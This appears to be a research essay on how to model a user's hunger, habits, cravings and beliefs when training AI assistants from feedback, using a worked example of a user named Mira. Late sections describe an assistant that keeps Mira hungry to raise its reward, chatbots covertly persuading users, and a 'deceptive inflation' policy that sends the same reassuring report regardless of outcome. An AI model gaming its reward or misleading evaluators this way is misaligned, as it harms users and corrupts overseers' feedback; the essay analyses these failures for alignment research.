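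The proof works backwards from the last step. At that step, the value of an action is just its immediate reward, which the summary determines by the first condition. One step earlier, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the summary it leads to. The first condition fixes the reward and the second fixes the probabilities of the next summary, so the summary gives the same value as the full history. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step.

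The summary need not predict everything the controller will observe. Subramanian and colleagues describe a system whose state has two components. The reward depends only on the first, and the second does not affect how the first evolves. The first component is therefore an information state by itself, even though it cannot be used to predict the second. For the same reason, the model can leave out the song in Mira's head. It has to include a vegetarian Mira's hunger, which affects tomorrow's scores even though it has no effect on today's.

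Researchers on state abstraction start from a fully known decision process and work out which states they can safely merge. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) call a division of the states into groups homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Their algorithm finds the coarsest homogeneous division that refines any initial one. If we start by grouping states with equal rewards, the result is known as a bisimulation, and it satisfies both conditions. For Mira, one round of splitting turns four groups into eight, and any further split would require bringing back her mood.

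Bisimulation is the strictest of the five kinds of abstraction that Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) distinguish in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. The others preserve, in descending order of strictness, the value of every action under every policy, the value of every action under the optimal policy, the best action and its value, or only the best action. The same researchers report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with any of the first four kinds yields a policy that is optimal in the original process, while planning with the last kind may not.

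Mira's case shows why a modeller might want one of the looser kinds of abstraction. In the table above, the expected value is 0.054 both when she is full and trusts the soup and when she is hungry and suspects it. In this two-day problem, an abstraction that preserves only values under optimal play can merge these two states, but a bisimulation cannot, because they may lead to different states tomorrow. For today's soup alone, two groups are enough, one for states in which she wants it and one for states in which she doesn't. But those groups leave out how much she wants it and how she will change, and the decision about buying ingredients depends on both.

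### What this requires of θ

If θ only has to select a reward function, two internal states with the same reward function can share a θ. But the transition function of a DR-MDP also requires that the current θ, world state and action be enough to predict the next θ. A θ that only labels Mira's present scores does not meet this second condition.

A modeller can fix this by letting several values of θ share one reward function, which the formalism allows. But the definition of influence compares sequences of θ with and without the system, so it would then count changes in θ that leave the reward function the same. If vegetarian Mira is hungry and the assistant gives her bread, θ moves from "vegetarian, hungry" to "vegetarian, full". Her scores for chicken soup and for receiving nothing don't change, yet under the definition the assistant has influenced her reward. Comparing sequences of reward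 functions instead would avoid this.

The conditions also help identify when an MDP built from a DR-MDP can store less than the entire history, a question Carroll and colleagues leave open. The entire history is always an information state, and a modeller can test any shorter record by checking whether it determines the expected reward and its own next value.

### What the assistant can see

So far the summary has been a function of Mira's internal state, which the assistant can't see. The assistant sees what she says and does, so its own summary has to be a function of that history. If Mira could belong to any of eight groups, a standard choice is the probability the assistant assigns to each group given everything it has observed. Subramanian and colleagues give this distribution as an example of an information state.

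Sometimes a much shorter record is enough. In another of their examples, a machine wears out unseen between inspections. The machine's condition after its last inspection or repair and the time since then form an information state, so the operator does not need to track probabilities for every level of wear. If Mira's appetite returned predictably after meals, the time and size of her last meal could stand in for her hunger.

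Some models of learning from human feedback already contain an unobserved state of this kind, but they differ on the second condition. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) gives the evaluator a hidden state that depends only on its previous value and the latest step, so this state meets both conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024) lets a person's internal state depend on everything that has happened so far. That state fixes the score of a step, given the world state and the action, but may not be enough to predict its own next value.

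### Approximate summaries

Exact sufficiency is a strict standard for summarizing a person. If a bad night's sleep lowers Mira's score for soup by a hundredth of a point, the exact summary has to include how she slept. Subramanian and colleagues ask how much a controller loses by using a summary that satisfies the two conditions only approximately, and do not try to show that a useful exact summary exists in general.

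Let ε_t be the largest error in the expected reward at step t when the controller uses the summary in place of the full history. Let δ_t be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next summary, which we can measure by adding up the absolute differences between the true and the predicted probabilities. An error in prediction matters more when the possible next situations differ more in value, so the bound multiplies δ_t by a factor ρ_{t+1}. With this measure of error, ρ_{t+1} is half the gap between the best and the worst estimated value at the next step. Over T steps, the error in the estimated value of an action at the start is at most

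α = (ε_1 + … + ε_T) + (ρ_2δ_1 + … + ρ_Tδ_{T−1}).

A policy that is optimal according to the approximate summary falls short of the true optimum by at most 2α, because the controller may overestimate the value of the action it takes by up to α and underestimate the value of the best action by up to α.

For a single meal, only ε_1 matters. Suppose the modeller merges the vegetarian group with the meat-eaters who suspect the soup, and scores soup at −9 for both. The largest error is 1, so the loss is at most 2 points. The actual loss is zero, because serving nothing is right for everyone in the merged group. Suppose instead that the modeller merges the hungry Mira with the full Mira, both of whom eat meat and trust the soup, and scores soup at +2 for both. The largest error is 4, so the bound is 8. The assistant will always serve the soup, so the full Mira loses 2 points. So the modeller can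 safely merge the first pair of groups, which choice data can hardly separate, but not the second.

The purchase of ingredients shows the effect of δ. Suppose the modeller plans with the four groups and averages the probabilities over the internal states in each. The rewards are exact, so both ε terms are zero. The largest prediction error arises when Mira is vegetarian and trusts the soup:

| Mira tomorrow | True probability if she is vegetarian, hungry and trusting today | Average for the vegetarian group |
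|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Eats meat, suspects the soup | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Eats meat, trusts it, hungry | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Eats meat, trusts it, full | 0.009 | 0.025 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.112. Tomorrow's best and worst values are 6 and 0, so ρ is 3 and α is 0.336. The group average underrates the purchase for this Mira by exactly α, giving 0.15 instead of 0.486. The loss is bounded by 0.672, and she actually loses 0.186 points when the assistant fails to buy.

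The bound gets weaker over long periods because the errors add up. With perfect predictions and an error of 0.1 points per meal, the bound on the loss is 0.2 points over one meal and 200 points over a thousand. Real losses may be far smaller, as in the first merger, but the bound does not guarantee this. The error ε measures the distance from Mira's evaluations, which a developer knows only through her feedback, so any distortion in the feedback also distorts the estimate of ε.

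### The summary depends on the menu

Reward sufficiency depends on X, the transitions the modeller considers. Suppose the assistant can also serve vegetable soup, which Mira knows is fresh. It scores 5 when she is hungry and −2 when she is full, whatever her diet. Hunger now affects the reward when Mira is vegetarian, so that group of states splits in two even for a single meal. The group in which she eats meat but suspects the chicken soup splits in the same way. If we ignore mood, the four groups become six, although nothing about Mira has changed.

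Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe a similar effect in how an agent represents its own experience. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her café. They conclude that an agent's goals determine which experiences it should count as the same, and they object to models that fix the states first and add the rewards afterwards. Mira's case runs in the other direction, since the options on offer determine which of her internal states count as the same. But their objection applies to her too, because a modeller who writes a short menu has already decided that some of her concerns will be left out of the model.

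If a home assistant can offer a vegetarian only two soups, one of them chicken, the chicken soup may score −10 whether she objects to killing animals or merely finds the taste of meat disgusting. The minimal summary for this menu then merges the two reasons. It would have to separate them if the assistant could also offer chicken grown from cells without slaughter. A general-purpose assistant has so many possible actions that almost any lasting fact about her values will affect the score of some transition. Its exact minimal summary may be hardly smaller than the full internal state, which makes the approximate version more useful.

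### Sufficiency does not divide the summary

A modeller who knows that hunger belongs in the summary still has to decide whether to put it in the evaluated state or in the preference parameter. Asking Mira after lunch to score tomorrow's soup may not settle this. If she scores it lower because she has just eaten, a reward-sufficient summary must include her fullness, whether her preferences have changed or she has made a mistake about tomorrow.

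A single summary can mix the state with the preference parameter. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) describes artificial agents with internal states, such as energy level, and a reward that depends on the distance between an internal state and a set point. Suppose an agent's temperature is one degree below its set point. The agent evaluates a little extra warmth the same way whether its temperature has just dropped by a degree or its set point has just risen by one, so the difference between temperature and set point is a sufficient summary for that evaluation. But a modeller would naturally put the temperature in the state and the set point in the parameter, and neither can be recovered from the difference alone.

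Even a summary that meets both conditions may omit what matters for judging a change. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana does not want to be nudged, but once a nudge has energised her, she does. Her scores and state transitions are the same as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the natural Bob. If they are right, a rule that uses only scores and transitions cannot give the right answer in both cases, because it must treat them alike.

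Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that such a model is incomplete, and that whatever distinguishes Diana from Bob should appear in the states or the rewards. They answer that collecting all the relevant information from people would be very hard in practice. A modeller could add a variable recording how each person came to have their present preferences, whether through exercise or through exposure to conspiracy theories. But if that variable changes neither the scores nor the transitions, the minimal summary will omit it, and the modeller would need some other reason to keep it.

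## Hunger, satiation and habit

A modeller does have a reason to put hunger in the evaluated state rather than the preference parameter. Every day Mira wants soup before lunch but not after it, and one fixed rule covers both attitudes. Economists write such a rule as a state-dependent utility function u(c, s), where c is what a person consumes and s is a state that affects how much utility she gets from it. Here s is internal, unlike the world state of the earlier sections. For Mira, u(soup, hungry) = 6 and u(soup, full) = −2.

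The notation alone doesn't settle whether hunger belongs in the state or the preference parameter. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses s for hunger, mood and addiction alike, and describes it as a variable that parameterizes a person's tastes, which sounds more like θ. Hunger depends on what someone has eaten, which favours putting it in the evaluated state. A modeller who knows how eating affects hunger can predict at breakfast that Mira will turn down food at nine and want it again by noon, without supposing that her tastes change twice in a morning.

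### A stock that records past meals

The standard economic model of choice over time computes the utility of each period's consumption afresh, so a second breakfast at nine is worth as much as the first one at eight. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, instead measure the utility of consumption as an increase over a level that earlier consumption has already reached. They restate the model in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (2007). A person starts period t with satiation y_t, and consuming x_t gives her

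v(y_t + x_t) − v(y_t),

after which her satiation becomes

y_{t+1} = γ(y_t + x_t).

Here v can be any concave utility function, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains one period later.

Suppose v(z) = 8z − 2z² for Mira and soup. One more portion is then worth 6 − 4y to her. This is 6 when y = 0 and −2 when y = 2, so a single function gives both of her original scores. Suppose also that γ is 0.8 per hour, so about half of her satiation wears off in three hours. She eats two portions at eight o'clock and nothing afterwards.

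| Time | Satiation | Value of one more portion |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00, before breakfast | 0 | +6.0 |
| 8:00, straight after breakfast | 2.00 | −2.0 |
| 9:00 | 1.60 | −0.4 |
| 10:00 | 1.28 | +0.9 |
| 11:00 | 1.02 | +1.9 |
| 12:00 | 0.82 | +2.7 |

Applying the update rule repeatedly gives y_t = γx_{t−1} + γ²x_{t−2} + …, plus whatever remains of the initial level. Mira's past meals affect her evaluation only through this sum. Whether she eats two portions at eight or 1.6 portions at nine, her satiation at ten is 1.28, and from then on she scores the same food identically. The stock therefore meets both conditions for a summary used in planning, because together with what she eats it determines the score and its own next value.

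This convenience depends on satiation wearing off at a constant rate. If a heavy meal wore off more slowly than a light one, the assistant might have to remember when she ate and how much. The right rate also varies between goods. Baucells and Sarin give the example of a trip to Hawaii, which may seem less attractive to someone who went there the year before.

### Habit works in the other direction

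Eating makes people want less food for a while, but some consumption makes them want more. Economists since Pollak (1970) have modelled this with a habit stock. In the version that Loewenstein and colleagues use, utility is v(c_t − s_t), so a person judges what she consumes against what she has got used to. The stock is a weighted average of past consumption:

s_t = (1 − λ)s_{t−1} + λc_{t−1},

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the habit forms and fades.

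Suppose Mira starts to drink two cups of coffee a day. Let λ be 0.5 and let v be the same function as before.

| Day | Habit stock | Utility with two cups | Utility with none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.0 | −10.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −16.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.9 | −20.1 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 1.0 | −22.0 | 23 |

By the fifth day, coffee leaves her barely better off than she was before she started drinking it, yet the difference between having it and going without has nearly tripled. A Bradley–Terry learner uses only differences in utility, so it would infer a growing preference for coffee without detecting that her utility has fallen even when she drinks it.

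Baucells and Sarin combine satiation and habit in one model. Consumption above the habitual level adds to satiation, and utility depends on both stocks. Suppose Mira consumed one unit in the first period, and γ and λ are both 0.5. With the same v, a second unit is worth 6 points to her if neither stock exists, 4 if only satiation does, 3.5 if only habit does and 2.5 if both do. The assistant has to track both stocks because they interact and can fade at different speeds. Baucells and Sarin observe that someone used to classical music may listen to it all day without tiring of it, while a newcomer soon has enough.

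### Reward as the reduction of a need

In the satiation model, a person who eats nothing gets a utility of zero however hungry she is. Hunger makes food more valuable but costs her nothing while it lasts. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start instead from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature and glucose close to their ideal levels, or set points. They define the drive D as a measure of how far the internal state H is from its set point H*:

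D(H) = (|h_1* − h_1|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^{1/m},

where h_i is the level of the i-th quantity and the exponents n and m are free parameters. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

The values n = 4 and m = 2 satisfy the condition n > m > 1, which Keramati and Gutkin need to reproduce several known patterns of animal behaviour. With these values and a single quantity, the drive is the square of the shortfall. If Mira is three units short of food, eating one unit reduces her drive from 9 to 4 and earns a reward of 5. If she is one unit short, eating one unit earns 1. At the set point, it takes her past her ideal level and earns −1, so one function again accounts for both wanting food and not wanting it.

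The formula also captures how one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. When Mira is two units short of food and not thirsty, a unit of food gives a reward of 3. If she is also three units short of water, the same food reduces her drive only from about 9.8 to 9.1, so the reward is 0.8. A summary of her internal state that included hunger but not thirst would therefore get the value of soup wrong, even though soup is the only option.

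A stable goal can also produce shifting priorities in artificial agents. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to pursue any given mixture of energy, safety and achievement, then trained a second network to choose the mixture, rewarding it only for a higher-level goal such as long survival. The second network learned to adjust the mixture to the agent's situation, and in the survival task it outperformed the fixed mixtures they tried. An observer who tracked only the mixture would conclude that the agent's preferences kept changing, even though its reward function stayed the same.

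### Why starving someone first gains nothing

Because each reward is a difference between two drives, the rewards over a series of steps largely cancel:

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T.

The total reward depends only on the first and last drives, because the ones in between cancel. Suppose Mira starts at her set point and loses one unit of energy an hour. If an assistant withholds food for three hours, her drive rises to 1, 4 and then 9, and the assistant loses 1, 3 and then 5 points. If it then gives her three units of food, she returns to her set point and it gains 9 points. Its total is zero, the same as if it had fed her every hour.

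The assistant gains nothing by starving her, but it loses nothing either. Keramati and Gutkin draw attention to this weakness. Without discounting, two policies with the same starting and final internal states are equally good, even if one of them brings the animal close to death on the way. They compare it to a walk over hills on which every climb can be made up for by a later descent. Their remedy is to discount later rewards. If each step counts d times as much as the one before, with d below 1, the total for a path that ends at the set point is

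D_0 − (1 − d)(D_1 + dD_2 + d²D_3 + …).

Maximizing this total is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives, so the path now matters.

This elegantly explains why an animal should be impatient. It offers little protection when the agent is an assistant, because with d close to 1 the penalty for three hours of hunger is close to zero, and a small saving on groceries could outweigh it. A designer who thinks hunger is bad for as long as it lasts can subtract the drive itself at every step instead of rewarding changes in it.

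Now suppose the developer trains the assistant with a reward that depends only on how much Mira enjoys each meal, not on how she feels between meals. The function that scores a meal is the same as before, but the reward no longer includes penalties for growing hunger. The next table compares these ways of scoring the same three hours.

| What the assistant's reward counts | Feed Mira one unit every hour | Withhold food, then feed her three units |
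|---|---|---|
| Every change in drive | 0 | 0 |
| Every change in drive, with d = 0.9 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Only the reduction in drive at meals | 3 | 9 |
| The drive itself as a penalty, measured each hour before any food | −3 | −14 |

If only meals count, the assistant earns three times as many points by making her wait. With these exponents, a meal after a wait of k hours earns k² points, so the average per hour keeps rising with the length of the wait. The satiation model would create a similar incentive if the assistant's objective were the average score per meal, because the model subtracts nothing for hunger itself. Baucells and Sarin find that a plan to maximize the single best moment has the consumer abstain first to build up craving.

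There is nothing wrong with people keeping themselves hungry before a good dinner, but it is a problem when the assistant keeps Mira hungry to raise its score. If hunger is part of the evaluated state, the definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use no longer covers this behaviour. A modeller who moves hunger out of the preference parameter therefore has to make sure that the fixed reward function scores being hungry as well as eating.

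### Food that tastes better than it nourishes

An animal can't wait until it has digested a meal to learn the meal's effect on its body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates this effect, K, from taste and smell, so the reward depends on the estimated K while the body responds to the real one. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then replaced the green key with a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals learned to peck it. For the other, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, and these animals never showed any interest in it, though water quenches thirst by either route. Artificial sweeteners cause the opposite mistake, because their taste leads animals to expect energy that the sweeteners don't contain.

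To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food. The bonus doesn't cancel over time, so their simulated agent keeps eating past its set point. They show that when the drive is the squared distance from the set point, two other changes would produce exactly the same rewards. If a portion supplies K units, the set point could be higher by T/(2K), or the agent could underestimate its internal state by the same amount, which would make it act hungrier than it is. For example, if T is 2 and K is 1, each change is one unit.

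Someone may keep eating crisps after dinner for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different model. She may enjoy the taste, which a fixed reward function can take as an input. Her set point may have moved, which fits naturally in the preference parameter. Or she may be misjudging how hungry she is, which is an error. All three explanations fit her eating equally well, so data on how much she eats cannot show which is right.

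### Choosing now for a different state of hunger

If hunger belongs only in the evaluated state, Mira's evaluation of tomorrow's soup should depend on how hungry she will be tomorrow, not how hungry she is today. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack one week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and asked them to choose it immediately. They made the offers at the same two times of day, so some people were hungry when they chose and others were full. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack for each of the four combinations of choosing time and eating time, with 50 participants in each.

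| When choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Both present and future hunger mattered, since the percentages differ between the two rows, which show present hunger, and between the two columns, which show future hunger. The 42 per cent should perhaps be 44, since the paper's counts put 22 of the 50 in that group, but this doesn't change the pattern. A more serious limitation is that Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, and people are also more tired at half past four than at half past one.

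Loewenstein and colleagues interpret the result as projection bias, a tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Someone who is now in state s′ and predicts her utility in state s arrives at

(1 − b)u(c, s) + b·u(c, s′),

where b measures the bias. At b = 0 she judges the soup by her hunger when it arrives, as she would if hunger were only in the evaluated state. At b = 1 she judges it by her hunger now, as she would if hunger were only in the preference parameter. With b = 0.4, a hungry Mira gives soup that will arrive when she is full a score of 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, and orders it. When it comes, it is worth −2.

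If we treat the percentages as utilities and assume the groups whose hunger was the same both times were unbiased, b is 0.31 for people who chose while hungry and 0.42 for people who chose while full. These estimates are rough, because a percentage of people is not a utility. They suggest that the employees put more weight on future hunger than on present hunger, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

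The hungry employees' choices of next week's snack seem better explained as mistakes than as real preferences of their present selves. Someone who picks crisps at five o'clock will eat them after lunch the following week, so it is hard to see why her present hunger should count. People also recognize the mistake in themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues note that sophisticated shoppers know they shouldn't buy food on an empty stomach. The best reading of the experiment therefore places future hunger in the evaluated state and the pull of present hunger in feedback error.

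The error may not average out over many requests. Suppose a soup maker costs Mira 120 points and lasts 100 days, and she values it at 1 point a day on average. On a day when she values it at 2, a bias of 0.4 leads her to expect 1.4 points a day, or 140 in all, so she buys it and loses 20. On other days she rightly doesn't buy it, but she needs only one day of high valuation to end up owning it. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with repeated chances to buy will on average buy too many durable goods, because they can delay a purchase but can't easily undo one. An assistant that accepts standing orders whenever its user feels like placing one would have the same problem.

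Read and van Leeuwen went back a week later at the promised time and let everyone choose again. Hunger alone did not determine the choice. Among people who were full on both occasions, 62 per cent of those who had asked for fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while almost nobody switched the other way. The share choosing an unhealthy snack in this group rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. These people were no hungrier than when they first chose, so they had not mispredicted their hunger.

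Read and van Leeuwen attribute the change to the extra weight people give to immediate payoffs. They illustrate it with a healthy option worth 25 now and 200 later and an unhealthy one worth 100 at both times. If future value counts half, the unhealthy option wins by 150 to 125 when both are available immediately. If both are delayed by one period, the healthy one wins by 112.5 to 100. A function of snack and hunger alone cannot reproduce this reversal, so the modeller must also record how soon the person will eat. It remains unclear whether her plan or her later choice is the better guide to what she wants, and knowing how hungry she was doesn't help answer that question.

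### Craving and addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, apply the same approach to cigarettes, alcohol and heroin. A person's utility depends on her present consumption c, on other goods and on a stock S of past consumption. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t),

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past use wear off. Becker and Murphy count a good as potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. A harmful addiction also involves tolerance, meaning that the same amount satisfies her less if she has used more in the past. Mira's coffee habit already has both features, and to turn it into a model of smoking we would only have to relabel the cups.

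Becker and Murphy hold that addicts have stable preferences and plan consistently. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that events such as divorce or unemployment both lower people's utility and lead them to take the drug. On this view, stopping them from taking it would make them even unhappier. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that such people will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term costs.

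They also address the suspicion that this is just another way of describing changing preferences. Rival theories often describe an addict as several personalities competing for control, whereas in their theory one plan covers the present and the future, so smokers should cut down today if they expect cigarettes to become more expensive. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds earlier evidence for this prediction very fragile and proposes a better test, using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet imposed. Consumption fell in response to the announcements.

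The fall in consumption is good evidence that smokers look ahead. It is weaker evidence that they have a single stable utility function, because a smoker who expected her preferences to change could also cut down in advance. The difference matters for policy. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* notes that on Becker and Murphy's model, a government should regulate addictive goods only for the harm they do to other people. This conclusion, like Stigler and Becker's about heroin, depends on a person having one utility function for life, which the fall in consumption does not establish.

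People also seem to predict their cravings badly, as they do their hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues report a study in which heroin addicts at a clinic for buprenorphine, a substitute drug, chose between extra money and an extra dose at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before receiving that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after. In another study, only 15 per cent of high-school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent of the whole group were. Some of this gap may be due to overconfidence about self-control, since even heavy smokers underestimated the chance that they would continue.

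A modeller can treat the effect of today's craving on an addict's order for next week as an error, just as with snacks. But the addict will also have a craving next week, when the dose arrives. If that craving enters the evaluated state as hunger does, relieving it counts as a benefit to her, and many people accept this for hunger but deny it for heroin. Whether a craving should count is a separate question from whether the equations fit. The equations don't require the craving to be in the state, since Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that shifts with experience could explain tolerance and addiction. The drug would then change the standard that defines the addict's bodily needs, and a modeller would have good reason to record the new standard in θ.

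## Beliefs

Mira's suspicion of the soup can put her off it as effectively as a full stomach. Fullness changes how much she values good soup, while suspicion changes what she thinks is in the bowl. If she is wrong about what is in it, she turns down a meal she would have enjoyed.

A person's belief can be evidence about an outcome she cares about, a source of error in her feedback, or something that matters to her in itself, as dread and hope do. The same belief often plays all three roles. If Mira eats fresh soup while suspecting that it has spoiled, she may give it a low score that follows from her evidence but is wrong about the soup. She also spends the evening worrying, which matters to her in itself. A model that gives beliefs only one place will misrepresent at least one of these roles.

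### Preferences that rest on beliefs

Decision theorists distinguish fundamental preferences, which rank fully described outcomes, from derived preferences, which rank actions by the outcomes a person expects from them. Expected utility connects the two. Let p be the probability that a hungry, meat-eating Mira in a low mood gives to the soup being fresh. If −8 is what spoiled soup is worth to her, then soup of uncertain freshness is worth

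6p − 8(1 − p) = 14p − 8.

At p = 0.5 the soup is worth −1, so she refuses it. She then finds a label with today's date, which she considers nine times as likely on fresh soup as on spoiled soup. By Bayes' rule p rises to 0.9, the soup is worth 4.6, and she eats it. Her preference between eating and refusing has reversed, but the values 6 and −8 have not changed.

If p were part of θ, showing Mira the label would count as influencing her reward, just as feeding her would if θ included hunger. The modeller can avoid this by putting the soup's actual freshness in the world state and using p only to interpret her choices.

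Which preferences count as fundamental depends on how fully the modeller describes the outcomes. Mira's vegetarianism looks fundamental if the outcomes are soup with chicken and soup without it. But if she avoids chicken only because she dislikes suffering and believes farmed chickens suffer, her preference is derived, and evidence about farms could change it.

### Changes that new information does not explain

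In standard rational choice theory, only learning changes a rational person's preferences, and it changes only the derived ones. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) doubt that this explains why a businessman devotes his life to charity after surviving a plane crash, or why a racist gives up his racism after becoming close to a new neighbour.

They explain such changes by what they call motivational salience. An option has many properties, and only some of them motivate a person at a given time. In the version that Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out, M is the set of properties that are salient to her, and she weakly prefers x to y exactly when

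{P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

The symbol ≥ stands for a weighing relation, a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. In their example, a person chooses among four cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. Her weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy only", then "sweet only", then neither.

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
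| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy; healthy only; sweet only; neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first place, and the other two tie for last |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first place, and the other two tie for last |
| None | All four tie |

When only sweetness is salient, a person picks a sweet, unhealthy cake over a healthy one that isn't sweet. Once health is salient too, she picks the healthy one. She may have known all along which cakes were healthy.

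The 2011 model attaches numbers to this idea. Each option x has a position x_j on each of several dimensions, S is the set of salient dimensions, and her utility is

u_S(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over all j in S.

The value functions v_j never change, so her preferences change only when S does. Dietrich and List derive this formula from two conditions, given continuous preferences and at least three dimensions that can affect her choices. The first is that she is indifferent between options that differ only on non-salient dimensions. The second is, roughly, that a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it.

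A defender of the standard theory could say that the businessman did learn something in the crash, such as how easily he could die. Dietrich and List point out that dimensions can lose salience as well as gain it. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring how a policy affects the poor, even though she still knows everything she knew about poverty. That change is hard to describe as learning. But an analyst who is free to choose S afterwards can explain almost any change, which is a weakness of their account. They answer that the two conditions become testable once there is independent evidence of what is salient to a person, for instance from how she perceives or imagines the options.

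Because the weighing relation is fixed, a modeller can put the salient properties in the evaluated state and keep a single reward function, as with hunger. But the difference between salience and belief still matters for correcting feedback, because the condition of the soup can show that Mira's p was too low, while nothing about the cakes shows that she ought to attend to health.

### A changed view on economic policy

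A voter supports a higher minimum wage because she values the extra pay at 3. Job losses would be worth −5 to her, but she thinks there won't be any. After a conversation with a chatbot, she puts their probability at 70 per cent, so the policy is now worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 to her and she opposes it. A second voter already thinks job losses are 70 per cent likely, but jobs are not salient to him, so he also values the policy at 3. The conversation makes jobs salient, and the policy's value to him falls to −0.5 too. A survey that measures only support for the policy will record the same change for both voters.

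Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured changes of this sort among 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

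The 21 points could come from corrected beliefs, new false beliefs, shifts in salience or a mix of these. Researchers could learn more by asking people, before and after the conversation, what they expect the policy to do. If their predictions stay the same while their support falls, information about the policy's effects is probably not the cause.

How long the change lasts is a weaker clue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. A shift in salience would fade like this as attention moved elsewhere, but so would a belief based on facts people had since forgotten.

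### Feedback on what a person thinks happened

False beliefs also distort what a system learns from feedback. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. The evaluator makes observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that the sequence of events s occurred. If G(s) is what the sequence is really worth to her, she judges by the believed return

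G_B(o) = the sum of B(s | o)G(s) over all sequences s,

and chooses between two sets of observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, with G_B as the score. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will then train the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

For example, Mira asks an assistant to get her a refund. The outcome is worth 10 to her if the assistant succeeds and 0 if it fails. She gives feedback before the money is due. Under policy A, the assistant succeeds 60 per cent of the time and reports the outcome honestly. Under policy B, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time and sends the same reassuring report either way, which leaves her 90 per cent confident of success.

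| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 50% |
| Mira's average confidence after the report | 60% | 90% |
| Average believed reward | 6 | 9 |
| Average true reward | 6 | 5 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 4.5 |
| Average underestimate | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two rows use Lang and colleagues' definitions. B fails half the time, and Mira then overestimates the result by 9. When it succeeds, she underestimates the result by 1. Training on her feedback favours B by 9 to 6, although A is better by 6 to 5. Evaluators seldom know the policy they are judging, but if Mira knew that B succeeds only half the time and reasoned correctly, she would still put its chance of success at 50 per cent after its reassurances, and the problem would disappear.

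B is a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because it increases both the average overestimate and the believed reward compared with the truly best policy. They call the opposite fault overjustification, in which a policy reduces the average underestimate but also lowers true reward. They compare such a policy to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

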